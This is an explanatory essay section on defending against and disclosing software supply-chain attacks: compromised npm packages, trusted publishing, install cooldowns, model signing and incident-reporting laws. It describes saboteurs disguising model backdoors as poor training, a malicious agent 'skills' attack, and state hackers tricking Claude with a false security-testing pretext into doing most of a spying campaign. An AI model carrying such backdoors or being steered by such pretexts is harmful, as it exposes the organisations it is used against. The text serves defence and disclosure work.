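People may react much more strongly to proven sabotage than to a bias that could be accidental. If so, a company has much more to lose from an obvious backdoor than from one that looks like poor training, which gives a saboteur good reason to choose the less obvious kind.

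## Defence and disclosure when naming does not deter, 2025–2026

Public exposure does little to deter attackers who don't mind being named or expect never to be identified, so developers have to make tampering harder. Publishing the details of an attack can still help its victims.

### What publication still achieves

The Mastra attack of June 2026 shows how much defenders can do before they know who is responsible. Microsoft's monitoring recorded the first tampered package eight minutes after the hackers released it. They had uploaded it manually, which stood out because Mastra normally automated its releases. The only change to the package was one added dependency, which nothing in the project's public code explained.

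Microsoft told npm's security team, and the registry removed the packages and cut off the hackers' access. Microsoft also published the addresses of the hackers' servers, the files to look for on an infected computer and the last clean versions of the packages. Two days later, it attributed the attack to North Korea. The attribution was still of some use to victims because the group had used the same second backdoor in earlier campaigns and mainly wanted cryptocurrency, so they knew what else to look for and which accounts to protect first.

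Removing a package without telling anyone helps only the people who haven't installed it yet. On 9 September 2026, somebody published a tampered version of a small package that connects AI assistants to other software. It was the newest version for less than 36 minutes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that 11 days later the security company CloudSEK found no public warning from the maintainer or in the main databases. The hackers' servers were still responding five days after the package was withdrawn. Anyone who had run it might still have been infected without knowing.

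Companies can also automatically share what they find. In autumn 2025, AWS detected about 150,000 packages that someone had uploaded to collect cryptocurrency rewards. It added each one to a shared list of malicious packages within 30 minutes of detecting it, so that other companies' tools could block it. During other attacks that year, AWS wrote to customers whose accounts showed suspicious activity.

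A public technical record can also support later charges or sanctions, though no government has yet used the companies' reports on the North Korean group for either purpose. Siebens and colleagues argue that defence alone has proved inadequate and that offenders must expect punishment too.

### Controlling who can publish

Mastra's automated releases used trusted publishing. Traditionally, a maintainer keeps a long-lived key, and anyone who steals it can publish. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a particular automated build in the project's code repository. The build identifies itself with a temporary pass, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

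But Mastra's maintainers could still publish by hand, so the system made the attack easier to notice without preventing it. GitHub, which runs npm, has been closing such gaps. Since May 2026, projects have been able to hold each release until a person approves it with a second login step. Since June, npm has frozen important accounts for 72 hours after their email address changes, which gives the real owner time to react. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says keys that skip the second login step will lose direct publishing rights around January 2027.

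The September attackers bypassed trusted publishing through the code repository. They could already change the project's main code, probably because they had infected a developer's computer. They edited three lines so that any change to the code would start a release, and 14 minutes later they altered the release process to run unattended. npm accepted the release because it came from the approved build. Human approval can fail too, as it did when LiteLLM's attacker used two engineers' stolen credentials.

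### Signed records of origin

Packages released this way usually carry a signed record of the source code and build that produced them. Users who check this record can reject a fake package built elsewhere. The September package passed the check because its record was genuine. CloudSEK noted that such a record shows where a package was built but doesn't show whether its source can be trusted.

In May 2026, hackers published 84 malicious files with valid records under the name of TanStack, a widely used set of web development tools. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA, the project that sets a standard for such records, explains the attack in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The hackers submitted a proposed change whose code ran with the project's own permissions and planted files in a storage area that the release process also used. When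 the next release began, the planted files stole the build's pass from memory and used it to publish.

SLSA argues that a stricter build system would have prevented this by isolating builds from one another and denying them access to the signing key. It also suggests that independent groups rebuild packages from the published source and compare the results. This would reveal code inserted during the build, but not code already in the source, as it was in September.

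Another, much simpler clue was that both of the build runs that released TanStack malware had failed. In SLSA's view, an alert about releases from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. As with Mastra, the way the hackers published the package was easier to recognise as suspicious than its contents.

### Pinned versions and install scripts

A developer can "pin" a package by recording its exact version, so that computers keep installing that version until someone deliberately changes it. Projects that had pinned an older version of Mastra were safe from the June attack.

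Pinning is particularly useful for AI agents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep researchers of an attack through "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The attacker publishes a harmless script that fetches the latest version of a package, waits for reviewers to approve the script, and then uploads a malicious version of the package. Review could not have caught this because the malicious code did not exist yet. Pinning the package takes almost no effort and would have prevented the attack.

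However, a developer who first pins a package during an attack locks in the malware. Pinning also preserves ordinary security flaws until somebody updates the package.

Since July 2026, npm has stopped packages from running scripts during installation unless the developer allows it. This would have blocked the Mastra malware, which ran from an installation script. But attackers can also put malware in the program itself. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with malware hidden in a function developers would call in normal use. The campaign may have earned the attackers about €231,000 in cryptocurrency.

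The security company Checkmarx thought the attackers were adapting to npm's new rule. The timing fits, since GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the rule on 9 June and the package appeared on 18 June. But hackers had hidden malware in ordinary code before. The rule still hinders attackers somewhat, because many computers install packages that they never run.

### Waiting before installing an update

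Developers can also refuse to install any version less than, say, a day old. The malicious versions of axios were available for about three hours, so a 24-hour wait would have avoided every malicious install. Axios gets about 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million in three hours. That is an upper bound on malicious downloads, because many projects ask for an older version. The number of infected computers would be lower still, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

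| Attack | How long the malicious code was available | Would a 24-hour wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Less than 2 hours | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About a month | No |
| indexed-btree, 2026 | Up to 3 months | No |
| MALFEX packages, 2023–2026 | Up to 3 years | No |

The blog post *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the attack on Nx, a programming tool, stole secrets from thousands of developers within a few hours. The first of the eight malicious npm packages known as MALFEX was published in August 2023, more than three years before Arghire (2026) reported on them in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*.

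Waiting seven days instead of one would not change any answer in the table, though it would help in some other cases. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, which found that eight had lasted less than a week.

Waiting works best against thieves who act quickly, such as the North Korean group, but no practical waiting period would stop a spy who leaves a backdoor dormant for months.

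Even if everyone waited to install new packages, attacks would not necessarily be discovered later, because security companies examine packages as they appear. Some discoveries do depend on users, though. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because he was running an early release.

The main drawback of waiting is that it delays urgent fixes. If hackers are already exploiting a flaw, a seven-day wait gives them another week. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, but it proposes security fixes immediately. That exception helps only if somebody has identified the release as a security fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period cannot distinguish an urgent fix from an attack. Sonatype sells a product that screens packages, but it is right that waiting works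 only if somebody checks new releases during the wait.

The programmer Simon Willison lists seven package tools that introduced an option to wait before adopting new releases between September 2025 and February 2026. Few projects had chosen to use one by that spring. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found 135 early adopters, about 9%. Most of their general delays were seven days. One project had mistyped the name of the setting, so it had no delay. Dependabot's new default delay probably protects more projects than further advice to set one would have.

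### Protecting models and training data

Similar measures can protect AI models. With model signing, a developer calculates a fingerprint for each file of weights and signs the list of fingerprints. Anyone who downloads the model can check its files against the signed list. If hackers broke into a distribution website and replaced a model's weights, the new files would not match the list.

As with software updates, a model's signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before the developer signed it. It also doesn't protect people who choose an altered version from another publisher, since that publisher can sign its own files. Waiting a week before use would help less with a new model than with a new software package, because nobody can yet scan a large model reliably.

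Developers therefore need to protect the model while they are building it. They can limit who can change the weights and training data, require two people to approve each change, and keep a log that neither can edit. For a closed model, they must also prevent theft. The weights of an open-weight model will be public anyway, so the concern is secret changes before release.

Keeping an exact copy of the training data would preserve evidence of poisoning even if the outsider responsible deleted the original web pages, though it would not prevent the poisoning. Investigators who later found a backdoor could search the copy for the documents that caused it and trace their source. This would make it a little easier to prove intent and identify the attacker, the two hardest steps in punishing sabotage of a model.

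### Laws that require reports

Most of the warnings described so far were voluntary. Several laws now require companies to report some attacks.

| Law | Who must report, and what | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products: severe security incidents and flaws that hackers are exploiting | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | 11 September 2026 |
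| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical-infrastructure organisations: major incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk": serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
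| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models: "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product or on its users' systems, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that sells software in the EU would therefore have to report it if it discovered that hackers had tampered with an update. Companies must file a final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within about a month for an incident.

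The law is weaker for maintainers of free software, among whom the North Korean group has been most active. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that "stewards" (organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source projects) do not have to report until 11 December 2027. The platform will not accept voluntary reports until later. An unpaid maintainer whose account has been stolen generally has no duty to report.

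Congress passed the American law in 2022, but organisations do not have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

The AI laws were not written mainly to address hidden tampering. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. In California, unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as a critical safety incident only if they lead to death or injury, so a developer that found a foreign backdoor before it hurt anyone might not have to tell the state.

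All four laws provide for reports to authorities, which is different from public exposure. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company reports to a national incident response team. That team passes the report to its counterparts in other affected countries and, normally at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the team may delay sharing it with the other countries for security reasons in exceptional circumstances. Companies must separately tell affected users about the problem, which they can do without naming a culprit.

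A confidential report does not damage the attacker's reputation, but it can help officials connect several attacks and prepare a penalty without revealing what they know. Its usefulness depends on what officials do with it. Secrecy can also reduce the pressure on companies to fix their weaknesses, as it may have done with CISA's report on phone networks.

### AI companies as reporters

AI companies have begun to publish reports on hackers who use their models. These companies can see the instructions hackers give the models while planning and carrying out an attack, which security companies usually can't. They can also close the hackers' accounts without help from a government.

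In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported a spying campaign it had detected in mid-September. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. They used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

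Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations and the authorities, and published a report about two months after it first noticed the activity, so victims could learn of the attack before the public did.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's account for omitting indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and malicious files. Without them, other companies could not search their own networks for signs of the attack or check the link to China. Anthropic also corrected its description of the hackers' speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Some critics suspected the account was marketing, since it made Claude look powerful and Anthropic vigilant.

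These criticisms do not show that the campaign was invented. An AI company has good reasons to keep some evidence private, because publishing it could reveal victims' data or show hackers how to avoid detection. But Anthropic could probably have published a few technical traces without doing either. The attribution to China rests on the company's word, so it is much weaker grounds for a penalty than Mandiant's 2013 report was.

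It is also hard to tell whether the group stopped. Anthropic gave it its own label, GTG-1002, and did not link it to any group that other companies were tracking. If the hackers returned with new accounts or another company's model, outsiders would have little chance of recognising them.

Account bans are probably only a modest obstacle to state hackers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese AI companies were using false accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A state intelligence service could do the same, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company can ban it. A ban would then deny it only the best closed models, which could still matter if they are much better at hacking.

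### When to publish

The best argument for publishing immediately is that attacks on packages do most of their damage within hours. In the Nx attack, more than four hours passed before anyone alerted npm, which then removed the malicious versions within an hour. Victims also need to change stolen passwords before the hackers use them. An accurate, thorough warning published a week later may come too late to prevent much harm.

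But a public report also alerts the hackers, who may delete evidence or quickly use the access they have left. If the report describes a flaw that has no fix yet, other hackers can exploit it. An early accusation may also name the wrong state, and a later correction will not reach everyone who heard the accusation.

Whether investigators should publish immediately or keep watching the hackers depends on how quickly the attack is spreading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 computers a day are installing a malicious package, and that three days of quiet watching would help investigators protect another 500 victims. Waiting would allow 3,000 new infections to prevent 500, so they should publish. If a careful spy is breaking into one organisation a month, waiting three days would allow only about 0.1 intrusions on average, so it makes sense to watch for longer, as Lumen did with Volt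 Typhoon, while privately warning the victims.

Investigators also don't have to publish everything at once. For a malicious package, they can immediately release its name, the affected versions and cleanup instructions. This tells the hackers little, since they will notice when the registry removes the package. Investigators can explain how they found it and name the state later, when the evidence is ready. North Korea was named later in this way after the Mastra attack.

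Disclosing a backdoor in an open-weight model would need more care. Users have to know which model is affected so that they can stop using it, but anyone who learns the trigger could activate the backdoor in every copy still running. Investigators should name the model first and withhold the trigger until most users have had time to replace the model. In the meantime, they could give the trigger privately to a few independent laboratories to check the accusation, so that the developer's customers would not have to take it on trust.
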